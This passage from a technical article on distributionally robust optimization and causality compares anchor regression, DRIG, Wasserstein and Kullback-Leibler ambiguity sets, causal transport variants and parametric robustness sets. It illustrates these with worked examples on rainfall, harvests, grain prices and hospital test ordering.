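One could correct for this by raising γ, but Oberst and colleagues show that the data generally do not determine ρ. With several anchors the noise can also change the shape of the set, and then no single γ restores it. A second proxy Z with independent errors solves the problem. For a single anchor, the penalty becomes

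Cov(R, W)·Cov(R, Z) / Cov(W, Z)

The measurement errors drop out of all three covariances, so this equals E[R_A²] for the true anchor. Both proxies must respond to every anchor that matters. If one questionnaire measures only smoking and the other only income, neither helps determine how noisy the other is.

With two proxies, the set can therefore include shifts of known strength in variables that nobody observed directly. Oberst and colleagues also allow sets that are not centred on the training average. A user who expects the climate to become drier can centre the set on drier years and needn't guard equally against wetter ones.

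### Changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. Suppose that speculation makes grain prices more volatile in some years without changing their average. The year then explains none of the prediction error, and anchor regression gives the same answer at every γ. The method DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), from *Causality-oriented robustness*, responds to such changes as well. It takes one calm environment as a reference and minimizes

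risk in the reference + γ·(average over environments of the excess over that risk)

Let S0 be the matrix of mean squares and products of the noise terms in the reference, and S_e the same matrix in environment e. The minimizer of this objective is minimax over all test distributions whose noise v satisfies

E[v·vᵀ] ⪯ S0 + γ·(average over environments of S_e − S0)

Here v is the whole noise vector, not an addition to it, so the set includes changes in the variance of each variable's noise and in the correlations between noises, up to γ times the average change in training. If the environments differ only in their averages, the method reduces to anchor regression.

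In the three-variable example, let N2 have variance 1 in the reference environment and 3 in a second environment of equal weight. The excess risk in the second environment is 2·b2², which averages to b2² over the two environments. The DRIG solution is therefore (1 + γ, 1)/(2 + γ), the same as with an anchor on X2. At γ = 5 it is (0.86, 0.14), whereas anchor regression remains at (0.67, 0.33), the least-squares solution for the pooled data.

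Differences in variance can also extend the set in many directions at once. With two environments, the difference in averages extends it in at most two directions, however many variables an experiment disturbed. If the disturbance raised the noise variance in every direction, DRIG protects in all of them. This requires the additional assumption that no environment has less noise than the reference in any direction, although *Causality-oriented robustness* also gives a weaker condition.

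As with anchors, the environments may differ in the mechanism of Y or in hidden variables. The set then includes these changes too, and a large γ no longer leads to the causal predictor.

### Nonlinear models through learned representations

All these results depend on linearity, because the proof writes the error as a fixed vector times the noise. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) applies the linear theory to latent variables instead of the observed features. It assumes that some nonlinear function maps the observed features to a smaller number of latent variables, and that these variables and Y follow a linear causal model with additive shifts.

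The CIRRL method has two steps. The first trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress the features and then reconstruct them, and encourages the compressed values in each environment to follow a normal distribution. Under suitable conditions, this recovers the latent variables up to an invertible linear map and a constant. The second step applies DRIG to the compressed values. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for prediction, because DRIG's linear predictor can undo it.

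The set now contains shifts that are simple in the latent variables but complicated in the observed features. In a photograph, a small change in the angle of the light alters thousands of pixels at once, and adding the same vector to every image can't reproduce the effect. Sola and colleagues prove that their predictor has the smallest worst-case risk among all functions of the features with a finite mean square, not just linear ones. To prove this, they assume that the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution, and that the average shift affects Y only through the latent variables.

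In a simulation, the researchers used a polynomial to map two latent variables to ten observed dimensions, and trained on one reference and four shifted environments with 2,000 records each. When they drew the test shifts from a χ² distribution, which is not elliptical, CIRRL showed no sign of losing its advantage over ordinary training and invariant risk minimization. They take this as a hint that the assumption of elliptical shifts could be relaxed.

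The encoder must also still recover the latent variables after a shift, which is harder to check. A large γ covers latent values beyond those in the training data, where the encoder's output depends on the assumed form of the function rather than on observations. The linear methods also relied on an assumption, linearity, to extrapolate, but a user can more easily judge whether a straight line plausibly extends the data than whether a neural network does.

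## When do the two approaches give the same predictor?

Two DRO problems can have the same ambiguity set, the same worst-case risk for every predictor, or only the same best predictor. Equal sets imply equal worst-case risks, and equal worst-case risks imply the same best predictor, but neither implication holds in reverse. Adding all mixtures of a set's members can enlarge the set, but it doesn't change any worst-case risk, because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its components. Problems with different worst-case risks can also have the same best predictor. In the three-variable example with normal noises, ordinary training and DRO over a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5 both select (0.5, 0.5), but the worst-case risk of that predictor is 0.5 under ordinary training and 1.57 over the ball.

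### A ball made of interventions

The two approaches agree most strongly when their sets of distributions are equal. This happens for a Wasserstein ball whose transport cost is infinite for changes to X1 or Y and equals the squared distance for changes to X2. The ball of radius r then contains exactly the distributions that result from interventions on X2 whose average size is at most r.

To prove this, take any member P of the ball. A transport plan with a finite total cost leaves X1 and Y where they were, so these two variables have the same joint distribution under P as in training. The plan therefore splits into separate plans, one for each pair of values (x1, y), and each carries the old conditional distribution of X2 to the new one. The total cost is the average of the separate costs, so the cheapest overall plan uses the cheapest plan at every pair:

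squared distance from P0 to P  =  E[ W_2( P0(X2 | X1, Y), P(X2 | X1, Y) )² ]

Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, prove this identity for any block of variables that the plan is not allowed to move. They also note that the ordinary Wasserstein distance can be smaller than the average on the right, because an ordinary plan can move the block.

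The last step is to turn a conditional distribution into a mechanism. Let q(u, x1, y) be the quantile function of X2 given X1 = x1 and Y = y under P, and let U be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X1 and Y. The assignment X2 := q(U, X1, Y) reproduces P, so P is the result of an intervention on X2. Visentin and Cheridito use the same construction to build their generative models. Conversely, an intervention on X2 cannot change the distribution of X1 and Y, because X2 causes neither of them. The resulting distribution lies in the ball whenever the average above is at most r².

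With normal noises, the identity also gives the radius at which each intervention enters the ball:

| New mechanism of X2 | Smallest radius that includes it |
|---|---|
| Y + N2 + t | the absolute value of t |
| X1 + N2 | 1 |
| N2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.73 |
| −Y + N2 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 4.36 |

The intervention in the second row is why the causal predictor is optimal from radius 1 on, but it is an odd one, because it makes the grain price respond to rainfall instead of the harvest. If interventions may change only how the price responds to the harvest, the set of allowed interventions is smaller than the ball. The smallest intervention that makes the price useless for prediction then removes its response to the harvest altogether, as in the third row, and the causal predictor becomes minimax only at a radius of √2.

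The ball also excludes interventions on X1. Adding them, with Y still generated by its mechanism, does not change the conclusion at radius 1 and above, because the causal predictor has a risk of 1 under the added distributions too.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, built a set of this kind for image classification. They divide the hidden features of an image into core features, which interventions do not change, and style features, such as brightness or posture. Their distance compares the distributions of the style features separately for each class and photographed object, then averages the results. It measures each change relative to the natural variation of these features. When the shifts and the natural variation are small, the worst-case loss is approximately the training loss plus a multiple of the average standard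 deviation of the loss among images of the same object in the same class. Unlike a penalty on the overall variance, this penalty does not discourage differences in loss between objects.

### Measurement error and the ridge penalty

Two different sets can still give every predictor the same worst-case risk. As with the faulty rain gauge, suppose that independent errors ξ_k with mean zero distort the recorded features. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write the resulting risk as

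E[(Y − (X + ξ)·b)²]  =  training risk + Σ E[ξ_k²]·b_k²

If the mean square of each error can be anything up to γ, the worst-case risk is the training risk plus γ·‖b‖², which is the objective of ridge regression.

A Wasserstein ball can give the same worst-case risk as the measurement-error problem if its plans may blur each record but not move it on average. The displacement D then has mean zero given the record, so D·b is uncorrelated with the prediction error e. The error becomes e − D·b, and the worst-case risk over displacements of mean square at most r² is the training risk plus r²·‖b‖². This matches the measurement-error problem for every b when r² = γ. The two sets of distributions still differ. The restricted ball includes distributions in which only the records of good harvests are blurred, which independent errors cannot produce. It excludes errors of variance γ on two gauges at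 once, since their total mean square is 2γ.

Without the restriction, the agreement weakens further. Errors of variance 1 on both features lead to the predictor (0.29, 0.43), which is also the solution for the equal-cost Wasserstein ball of radius 0.67. But its worst-case risk is 0.86 under the errors and 1.24 in the ball, where displacements can depend on the prediction error and increase it. The ball's worst-case risk therefore overestimates the damage from faulty gauges, even though the fitted coefficients are right for handling them.

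If only the price is recorded with error, the penalty is γ·b2², and the objective is the same as in anchor regression with an anchor that shifts the price. A misreported price and a real price change affect the predictor in the same way, as long as nothing else depends on the price.

### When the relation to all features never changes

The weakest form of agreement, in which the two approaches share only the best predictor, can hold for a very large collection of ambiguity sets. Under covariate shift and squared error, the conditional mean m(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the best predictor for every distribution in the ambiguity set. It therefore solves the DRO problem for every set of feature shifts, provided that the class of predictors contains m and the features stay in the region where the training data determine m.

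With finite data, m must be estimated. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the model class contains the true conditional distribution, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is minimax optimal, even though it doesn't use the test distribution. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) explains why for linear regression with bounded features. Least squares becomes accurate at every point, so it doesn't matter how often each point occurs in the test data.

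According to the same work, this protection disappears if the true relation is not linear. Suppose that Y = X² + noise and X is uniform between 0 and 1 in training. The best line is then x − 1/6. If X is later uniform between 1 and 2, the best line is 3x − 13/6. At X = 2, the old line predicts 1.83, but the mean of Y is 4. The best line therefore depends again on the choice of set.

A ball over the joint distribution falls outside this case because it can reweight the noise in Y. Suppose there are no features and Y is 1 in one year out of ten and 0 in the others. The mean is 0.1, but every Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.51 or more leads to the prediction 0.5, since it contains a distribution in which both outcomes are equally likely. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) gives an example with a small group that the model predicts badly and a large group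 with noisy outcomes. The worst case over the joint distribution consisted mainly of noisy records from the large group. The worst case over the features alone picked out the small group, regardless of the noise level.

In the cause model, where X1 and X2 are both parents of Y, the sets of feature shifts, the intervention set and (with normal noises) the Kullback-Leibler ball all give the causal predictor, (0.5, 0.5). So a standard ball can yield the causal predictor, but in this model ordinary training does too. The equal-cost Wasserstein ball does not, because it shrinks the coefficients.

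### Effects of effects

The sets above are equal because X2 has no effects on other variables. Suppose we add the price of bread, X3 := X2 + N3, where N3 is independent noise with variance 1. A decree that changes the grain price now also changes the bread price, but a transport plan can change the grain price alone.

Suppose that a user expects interference with grain prices and therefore allows only X2 to shift. The worst-case risk over a ball of radius r is then (√(training risk) + r·|b2|)². For radii of 0.41 or more, the solution is (0.67, 0, 0.33), which uses the bread price instead of the grain price. Its risk is 0.67 throughout the ball. If a decree then fixes the grain price at 4, the bread price changes too, and the risk rises to 3. The causal predictor, which uses only rainfall, still has a risk of 1.

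Whether transport or the structural causal model is the right description can depend on when the data are collected. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) distinguishes a sample taken at the moment of a disturbance, when only the disturbed variable has changed, from one taken after the variables it affects have responded. On the day of the decree, bakers may still charge prices based on the old grain price, so the bread price is as informative as before and the predictor's risk stays at 0.67. Transport describes that day, while the structural causal model applies once the bakers have adjusted their prices.

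For linear models, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write the full response to an intervention as a matrix product in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, a study of advice to people whom a model has rated unfavourably. If an intervention adds a vector a to the assignments, the features change by G_xᵀ·a and the target by G_yᵀ·a, where G_x and G_y collect the direct and indirect effects. In the bread example, adding t to the grain price raises both prices by t and leaves the harvest unchanged. Adding t to rainfall raises the harvest and both prices by t.

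Ordinary distances between records therefore mismeasure the size of an intervention. In an example from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, two people count as similar if their education and income differ by less than 0.1 in total. Raising someone's education by 0.05 stays within that limit if income does not depend on education. But if each unit of education adds two units of income, the same intervention also raises income by 0.1, and the total difference of 0.15 exceeds the limit.

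One repair is to give shifts in bread prices a small length too. This restores the causal predictor when the radius is large enough. But a shift of t in both prices now has length 1.41·t, so any ball that contains it also contains a shift of 1.41·t in the grain price alone. This makes the solution unnecessarily cautious at smaller radii.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, move the noise terms instead of the features. They keep the noises independent of one another and compute the features from the unchanged structural equations, so bread prices follow grain prices automatically. At any radius, their ball lies inside one that preserves only the causal graph and lets the equations change, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball. They simulated age and education, with a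 linear effect of age on education. At a radius of 0.4, the worst-case mean of the squared difference between the two was 30% higher in the graph-based ball than in theirs, while that of the squared sum was only 2% higher.

The smaller ball suits disturbances that act through the noise. It excludes a reversal of the harvest's effect on prices, because that would change an equation rather than the noise. Unless the ball is defined to keep the noise of Y fixed, it also includes changes to the harvest that no intervention on the features could cause.

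### What happens at large radii

As the radius grows, the solutions go different ways. These are the results for linear predictors in the original three-variable example, with normal noises:

| Ambiguity set | Solution at large radius |
|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler ball around the true distribution | (0.5, 0.5), as at every radius |
| Kullback-Leibler ball around n records | smallest maximum error on any record |
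| Wasserstein ball, equal costs for both features | (0, 0) |
| Measurement error on both features | approaches (0, 0) |
| Wasserstein ball that moves only X2 | (1, 0) |
| Hard interventions on both features | (1, 0) |

The second row follows because a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius log n, or 4.6 for 100 records, contains every distribution that puts all its weight on a single record. The predictor then depends on the worst points of the training support, so a single misrecorded harvest can determine it.

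For hard interventions, suppose that the set lets us fix all the features at any value x, and that Y := f(X_pa) + N_Y. The risk of a predictor h is then

Var(N_Y) + (f(x_pa) − h(x))²

so its worst case over x exceeds Var(N_Y) unless h equals f everywhere. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) attributes the uniqueness result for linear f to Meinshausen and extends it to nonlinear f. The causal predictor survives at this extreme because Y still responds to its causes, whereas the equal-cost Wasserstein ball breaks that response.

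The two approaches can disagree even at an arbitrarily small radius, because an ordinary Wasserstein ball can include distributions in which the causal relation no longer holds. Visentin and Cheridito consider a cause X that is ε or −ε with equal probability, and a target Y that is the sign of X, so the mechanism predicts Y perfectly. Moving every X to 0 and leaving Y unchanged shifts the distribution by a distance of only ε, but X then carries no information about Y, and no predictor has a mean squared error below 1.

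### Is causal invariance a special case?

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call causal inference "a specific instance of distributional robustness", where the uncertainty set contains all distributions that interventions on the features can generate. In this sense, the claim is true by definition, because DRO allows any uncertainty set. The uniqueness result for hard interventions makes the claim somewhat more informative by showing that the causal predictor is the only DRO solution for this set.

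Causal invariance is not a special case of distributionally robust optimization over the standard balls unless causal information is added, because the effect model and the cause model share every ball but have different causal predictors. A ball can match a set of interventions once the transport cost encodes which variables may move and which must respond. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen say that their own distance has to be inferred from the data, because the method isn't given the features that are prone to shift.

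## How is an ambiguity set built from mechanism changes in a causal graph?

A transport cost states only indirectly which parts of a system can change. With a causal graph one can state it directly. The joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given its parents,

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | x_pa(1)) · ... · P(xn | x_pa(n))

and the user decides which of these factors may change and by how much. The ambiguity set contains every product in which the chosen factors stay within those limits and the other factors are the same as in training.

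### A policy for ordering tests

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use a small medical model as an illustration. Half of the patients have a disease (Y = 1). Doctors order a laboratory test (O = 1) for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The test result L is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. The joint distribution is

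P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L | O, Y)

A new guideline or a staff shortage can change the middle factor, the ordering policy, but it does not change how common the disease is or how the disease affects the blood.

A model trained on both O and L learns that an order is a sign of disease, so it gives untested patients a 27% probability of being sick. A second predictor ignores the order and uses only the result, and it predicts 50% for untested patients. Y has no parents here, so the causal predictor predicts 50% for every patient. The table gives the log loss of all three, which is the average over patients of minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the truth.

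| Healthy tested | Sick tested | Order and result | Result only | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (training) | 73% (training) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 27% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 73% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

If every policy is possible, the causal predictor is minimax, because no predictor can achieve a loss below 0.69 when nobody is tested. But the result-only predictor has the same worst case and a lower loss whenever anyone is tested, so there is no reason to choose the causal predictor. The minimax theorem for the causal predictor used a larger set, in which the meaning of a test result could also change. Here P(L | O, Y) is fixed, so the result-only predictor can rely on test results keeping the same meaning.

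Allowing every policy is also unrealistic, because no hospital tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. If testing rates change only a little, the model that uses both the order and the result is still the best of the three, so the limits on the change matter as much as the choice of factor.

### Worst-case shifts of a chosen conditional

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria) sets the limit with a fraction α. The user sorts the variables into an immutable group Z, a mutable group W and the rest, V, which gives the factorization

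P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z)

In the example, W is the test order and Z is the disease status. Only the middle factor, the distribution of W given Z, may change, and no value of W may become more than 1/α times as probable given Z as it was before. Finding the worst case is equivalent to selecting the fraction α of the records with the highest average loss, using only W and Z to select them and leaving the distribution of Z unchanged.

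The method evaluates a fixed model and does not train a new one. Let μ(W, Z) be the model's average loss for given values of W and Z. The worst-case risk is

inf over η of E[ η(Z) + max(0, μ(W, Z) − η(Z)) / α ]

This resembles the dual form of the conditional value-at-risk, except that the threshold η depends on Z. A separate threshold for each value of Z makes every kind of patient contribute the same fraction of its records, whereas a single threshold allows the worst case to consist mainly of one kind. In a test on a real diagnostic model, the worst case under an unrestricted shift in the features had a very different age distribution from the data. A shift in test orders alone left the age distribution unchanged.

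In practice one has to estimate μ and η, and flexible machine-learning estimates converge slowly. The researchers therefore fit them on one part of the data and apply them to another, then add a correction based on how much the actual losses of the selected records differ from the estimate of μ. They prove that the error of the resulting estimate shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of records, even if the errors in μ and η shrink more slowly. They also derive confidence intervals, whose width grows roughly like 1/α, so small fractions require a lot of data.

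They tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, which ordered a certain test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case selection reached a 23% testing rate at α = 0.39, and the estimated accuracy there was close to the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. The worst case is only meant to be a lower limit on accuracy, so a close match also depends on the second hospital's testing policy being nearly as unfavourable as possible. Accuracy is also a weak measure for this task because only 2.1% of visits involved sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate.

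The worst-case records also helped diagnose the model's weaknesses. As α fell, so did the correlation between sepsis and test orders in the selected records. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although doubling the testing rate reduced its performance only slightly. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, performed better, clearly so at α = 0.1 and below.

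Thams and colleagues object that a single fraction, α, gives the user too little control over the kind of change. In their example, the worst-case policy always tests healthy patients more often and sick patients less often than before. At α = 0.5 it tests 54% of the healthy and 46% of the sick, and below α = 0.27 it tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A larger α makes the change smaller, but its direction remains implausible. They regard the two approaches as complementary, since a fraction requires less knowledge of how the policy might change.

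### Parametric robustness sets

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change by a few parameters. They assume that the conditional distribution of the shifting variable W has the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) · exp( η(Z)·T(W) − c(Z) )

where T(W) is a statistic such as W itself, g(W) is a fixed base weight, η(Z) (now a parameter and not a threshold) controls how W depends on Z, and c(Z) makes the probabilities add to one. This is an exponential family, which includes the normal distribution. For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order it is no restriction at all, because η(Z) is then just the log-odds, the logarithm of P(O = 1 | Z)/P(O = 0 | Z). A shift replaces η(Z) by η(Z) + s(Z; δ), where s is a function chosen by the user and δ = 0 gives the training distribution. Several mechanisms can shift at once.

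For test ordering, one might choose s = δ0 + δ1·Y, where δ0 changes the log-odds of a test equally for everyone and δ1 adds a change for sick patients. With δ1 = 0, sick patients get more tests than healthy ones however large δ0 is. A doctor can inspect the worst case under one set of limits on δ0 and δ1, identify what is implausible about it, and tighten the limits to rule it out.

Every distribution in such a set reweights the training data, so in principle one can estimate each expected loss with a weighted average, a method known as importance sampling. But the weights can become very unequal, and finding the worst δ is a hard optimization problem because the loss can have several local maxima. Thams and colleagues therefore replace the loss by its second-order approximation around the training distribution:

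E_δ[ℓ]  ≈  E[ℓ] + δ·G1 + ½·δᵀ·G2·δ

If s = δ and T(W) is a single number, the two coefficients are

G1 = E[ Cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z) ]

G2 = E[ Cov(ℓ, (T(W) − E[T(W) | Z])² | Z) ]

The first coefficient is easy to interpret in the example. Raising the log-odds of a test gives more weight to tested patients, so the average loss rises if their losses are larger than those of untested patients with the same disease status, and falls if they are smaller. Both coefficients are averages over the training data and can be computed without reweighting it.

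In the example, the model that uses the order and the result has G1 = −0.026 and G2 = 0.082 for a uniform change δ0. A small increase in testing therefore lowers the loss, because more results are available, while a large change in either direction raises it. The approximation is within 0.01 of the true loss at δ0 = −1 and δ0 = 1. It is too high at δ0 = −2 (0.75 instead of 0.69) and at δ0 = 2 (0.65 instead of 0.60), but it still correctly gives −2 as the worst shift between −2 and 2.

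Thams and colleagues prove that when a single variable shifts, the approximation's error is at most ½·‖δ‖² times the largest change in the second-order coefficient between the training distribution and the shifted one. For a linear model with a normally distributed anchor whose mean shifts, that coefficient does not change, so the approximation is exact and gives the same worst case as anchor regression. The approximation could in principle extend anchor regression to nonlinear models, but training a predictor would require solving a minimax problem, which they leave open.

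Finding the worst δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ λ is now a *trust-region problem*, for which fast algorithms exist even when the quadratic curves upwards. The quadratic approximation has lower variance than importance sampling but adds some bias, and which matters more depends on the variable being shifted. In simulations of test ordering, importance sampling remained accurate for large changes in testing rates, while the approximation moved further from the true loss. For shifts in the patients' average age, the approximation remained accurate, while importance sampling gave erratic estimates because it relied on a few records with enormous weights.

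Their main experiment used faces generated by a neural network from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, with a known causal graph over the attributes. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the images and searched over 31 parameters with λ = 2, repeating the search on 100 validation samples.

| Search method | Estimated accuracy at its worst shift | True accuracy there | Average time |
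|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 s |
| Importance sampling | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 s |

The classifier's accuracy without a shift was 91.2%. The approximation found a more damaging shift than importance sampling did in 96 of the 100 samples. Importance sampling tended to choose shifts that only looked damaging in the sample. When the researchers used importance sampling to evaluate the approximation's shift, its estimate was about as accurate as the approximation's. A typical worst-case shift raised the share of bald people among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. At λ = 8, accuracy dropped by an average of 23 percentage points.

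The generated images allowed every estimate to be checked against the truth, but they also guaranteed that the relationship between a face's attributes and its appearance never changed. In real photographs, the lighting or camera might also differ, and the method covers such changes only if the data record the relevant variables.

### Order, graph and equations

Both methods above only reweight existing records, as f-divergence balls do, so they cannot use an emergency department's records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care, where different events occur. Causal knowledge can also restrict optimal transport, which creates new records. Three versions of this approach use progressively more causal knowledge.

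*Adapted transport* uses only the order of the variables. A plan links each old record x to a new record x′. The new values of the first i variables may depend on the old values of those variables but not on the old values of later variables. The same must hold with x and x′ swapped.

In the three-variable example, with the order rainfall, harvest, price, requiring an adapted plan rules out the worst case of the ordinary Wasserstein ball, in which rainfall decreased in the years when the harvest was better than rainfall could explain. An adapted plan must set rainfall without using the harvest. If the harvest is held fixed, the causal predictor's risk is highest when the plan shifts all rainfall by the radius r. This worst-case risk is 1 + r² instead of (1 + r)², which is 2 instead of 4 at a radius of 1. An adapted plan can still change rainfall without the harvest responding.

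*G-causal transport*, introduced by Patrick Cheridito and Stephan Eckstein, uses the causal graph G. As Visentin and Cheridito define it, a plan must have the form

x′_i = g_i( x_i, x_pa(i), x′_pa(i), U_i )

with independent noises U_i, and again the same must hold in reverse. The new value of a variable may therefore depend on its own old value and on the old and new values of its parents. Both the old and the new distribution must be ones that some structural causal model with graph G could produce. The functions in that model are otherwise free, so a weak effect in training can become a strong one.

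*Structural causal transport* is the method of Ehyaei and colleagues described earlier, which moves the noises and keeps the equations. Write g for the function that computes all the variables from the noises. For X1, Y and X2 in the running example,

g(N1, N_Y, N2) = ( N1, N1 + N_Y, N1 + N_Y + N2 )

The theory assumes that g is invertible, so its inverse recovers the noises from the data. The function g then maps every distribution in the ball around the noise distribution back to the original variables. The theory also assumes that the transport cost splits into a separate cost for each noise. A shift in rainfall therefore counts only once, in the cost for the rainfall noise, although it also changes the harvest and the price.

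For the same cost and radius, the adapted ball fits between the G-causal and ordinary balls in the nesting described earlier:

structural ball ⊆ G-causal ball ⊆ adapted ball ⊆ ordinary ball

Each version permits fewer transport plans. The distance between two distributions is a minimum over the permitted plans, so it can only increase, and fewer distributions lie within the radius.

One might expect a set with more causal knowledge to favour the causal predictor more strongly. The example shows the opposite. Suppose that only the price may move and that rainfall and the harvest keep their joint distribution. Among linear predictors, the radius at which (1, 0) becomes minimax is as follows:

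| Transport | Knowledge used | Smallest radius for (1, 0) | Change in the price at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1 | price responds to rainfall instead of the harvest |
| Adapted | order | 1 | the same |
| G-causal | graph | 1.41 | price responds to neither |
| Structural | equations | none | – |

The graph has no arrow from rainfall to the price, so G-causal transport excludes the first of these changes. Structural transport excludes the second too, because the price always remains the harvest plus independent noise. Only the noise can grow, and the solution is

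b2 = 1 / (1 + (1 + r)²),  b1 = 1 − b2

which is (0.8, 0.2) at a radius of 1 and approaches (1, 0) without reaching it. A price decree lies outside the structural ball at every radius, since a fixed price would require noise that exactly cancels the harvest. Knowing the equations is an advantage only if they will survive the change that the user fears.

### How fast the radius can shrink

The equations help most with sampling error. To protect against it, the ball around the data must contain the true distribution with high probability. With N records of d numerical variables, the ordinary Wasserstein ball needs a radius of order N^(−1/d) when d is at least 2p + 1, where p is the exponent in the transport distance. With ten variables, halving the radius requires about a thousand times as much data.

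Ehyaei and colleagues prove that for structural transport a radius of order N^(−1/(2p)) is enough, whatever the number of variables. At p = 1, halving the radius takes only four times as much data. The rate improves because the noises are independent. From 100 records of the three-variable example, we can recover 100 values of each noise and combine them in a million ways. Mapping these combinations forward approximates the true distribution much more densely than the original 100 records do. The slow rate arises because a high-dimensional space is hard to cover with points, but here it is enough to cover each one-dimensional noise separately.

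The rate holds when the equations are known and the data are bounded. Estimating the equations introduces errors that distort the recovered noises. Ehyaei and colleagues show that a relaxed version of their distance converges as the estimated equations approach the true ones, but this result does not give a convergence rate. They leave for future work a dual form of the worst-case risk, which would make it easier to train predictors against this ball.

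### A small distance and a large change in the best risk

Causal restrictions also affect whether a good approximation to the distribution leads to a good decision. In the earlier example from Visentin and Cheridito, X is ε or −ε and Y is the sign of X, so the smallest possible mean squared error in predicting Y from X is 0 for every positive ε. As ε goes to 0, the distributions converge in the ordinary Wasserstein distance to one where X is always 0, but the smallest possible error under that limit is 1.

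The G-causal distance rules out the ordinary plan, which moves X by only ε, to 0, and leaves Y unchanged. In reverse, that plan would move X from 0 to either ε or −ε depending on Y, which comes later in the graph. A permitted plan must match the two values of Y at random. Half of the pairs then differ by 2 in Y, so the distance stays above 1 however small ε is.

Visentin and Cheridito prove that, under the G-causal distance, the lowest risk among predictors that use only the target's parents cannot have such a jump if the loss is convex in the prediction and changes at a bounded rate with the data. This result matters most for training on artificial data, because a generator's distribution may be close to the true one in the ordinary sense and still not preserve the relation the predictor relies on.

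A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple random noise into realistic data by a sequence of invertible steps. In a *G-causal normalizing flow*, each step produces one variable from its own noise and the values of its parents in the graph. The user supplies the graph, and the network learns the mechanisms. Training uses ordinary maximum likelihood, which minimizes a Kullback-Leibler divergence. On a bounded domain, the G-causal distance is at most a constant times the square root of that divergence.

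To test it, they drew 10,000 records from the linear model in their regression experiment, trained several generators on them, and used each to produce 10,000 artificial records. They then fitted a regression on the parents of the targets to each artificial dataset and tested it under interventions. With ordinary generators the regression was still stable, because it used only the parents, but its worst-case error was clearly higher than with the causal flow. However, they gave the causal flow the correct graph, and 10,000 records is a large sample for a method meant for data-poor problems such as finance.

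In a separate test, they chose portfolios of 100 stocks using 20 market factors. Portfolios that depended only on the causal parents of the returns kept a stable ratio of return to risk under interventions, while the ratio for the other portfolios fell quickly.

### Two meanings of "causal"

In optimal transport, "causal transport" often refers to plans that do not look ahead in time. This is the one-directional form of adapted transport and needs no causal graph, so Visentin and Cheridito call it "one-sided" adapted transport instead.

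The two meanings can differ even when the order of events is certain. Suppose traders agree on a forward price for grain in June, based on the weather so far, and the harvest follows in August. A plan that moves the price first and the harvest second is causal in the temporal sense. But the price doesn't cause the harvest, and changing it by decree in June would not affect the harvest. A ball based on such plans is useful for investment or inventory problems because it accounts for what a decision-maker could know at each date, but it gives no reason to distrust the June price as a predictor of the harvest.

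### What if the graph is wrong?

An ambiguity set built this way depends on the causal graph, and a wrong graph can seriously understate the worst-case loss. In the test-ordering example, suppose that an analyst reverses the arrow between disease and test order. The distribution then factorizes as P(O) · P(Y | O) · P(L | O, Y), which fits the training data just as well. The analyst now lets the testing rate P(O) change and holds P(Y | O) fixed. Under these changes, the model that uses the order and the result never has a loss above 0.58, because it stays calibrated for both tested and untested patients. Under the true graph, its loss can reach 1.20.

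The error is visible in the analyst's worst case, where nobody gets tested and the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 27%, even though a hospital cannot reduce disease by cancelling tests. Thams and colleagues give a similar example in which a shift in test ordering alters the patients' ages. Their formulas still give a worst-case loss for such shifts, but the loss no longer corresponds to a possible change in policy. They warn that an evaluation that misses important real changes can create false confidence.

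The methods differ in how much of the graph must be correct. For a worst-case shift in test orders, one needs only the variables that affect both doctors' decisions to test and the outcomes. According to *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, the result describes a real policy change if Z contains enough variables to remove any confounding between the test order and its effects. If doctors also respond to how ill a patient looks, and nobody records this, past test results do not reliably show what testing everyone would reveal.

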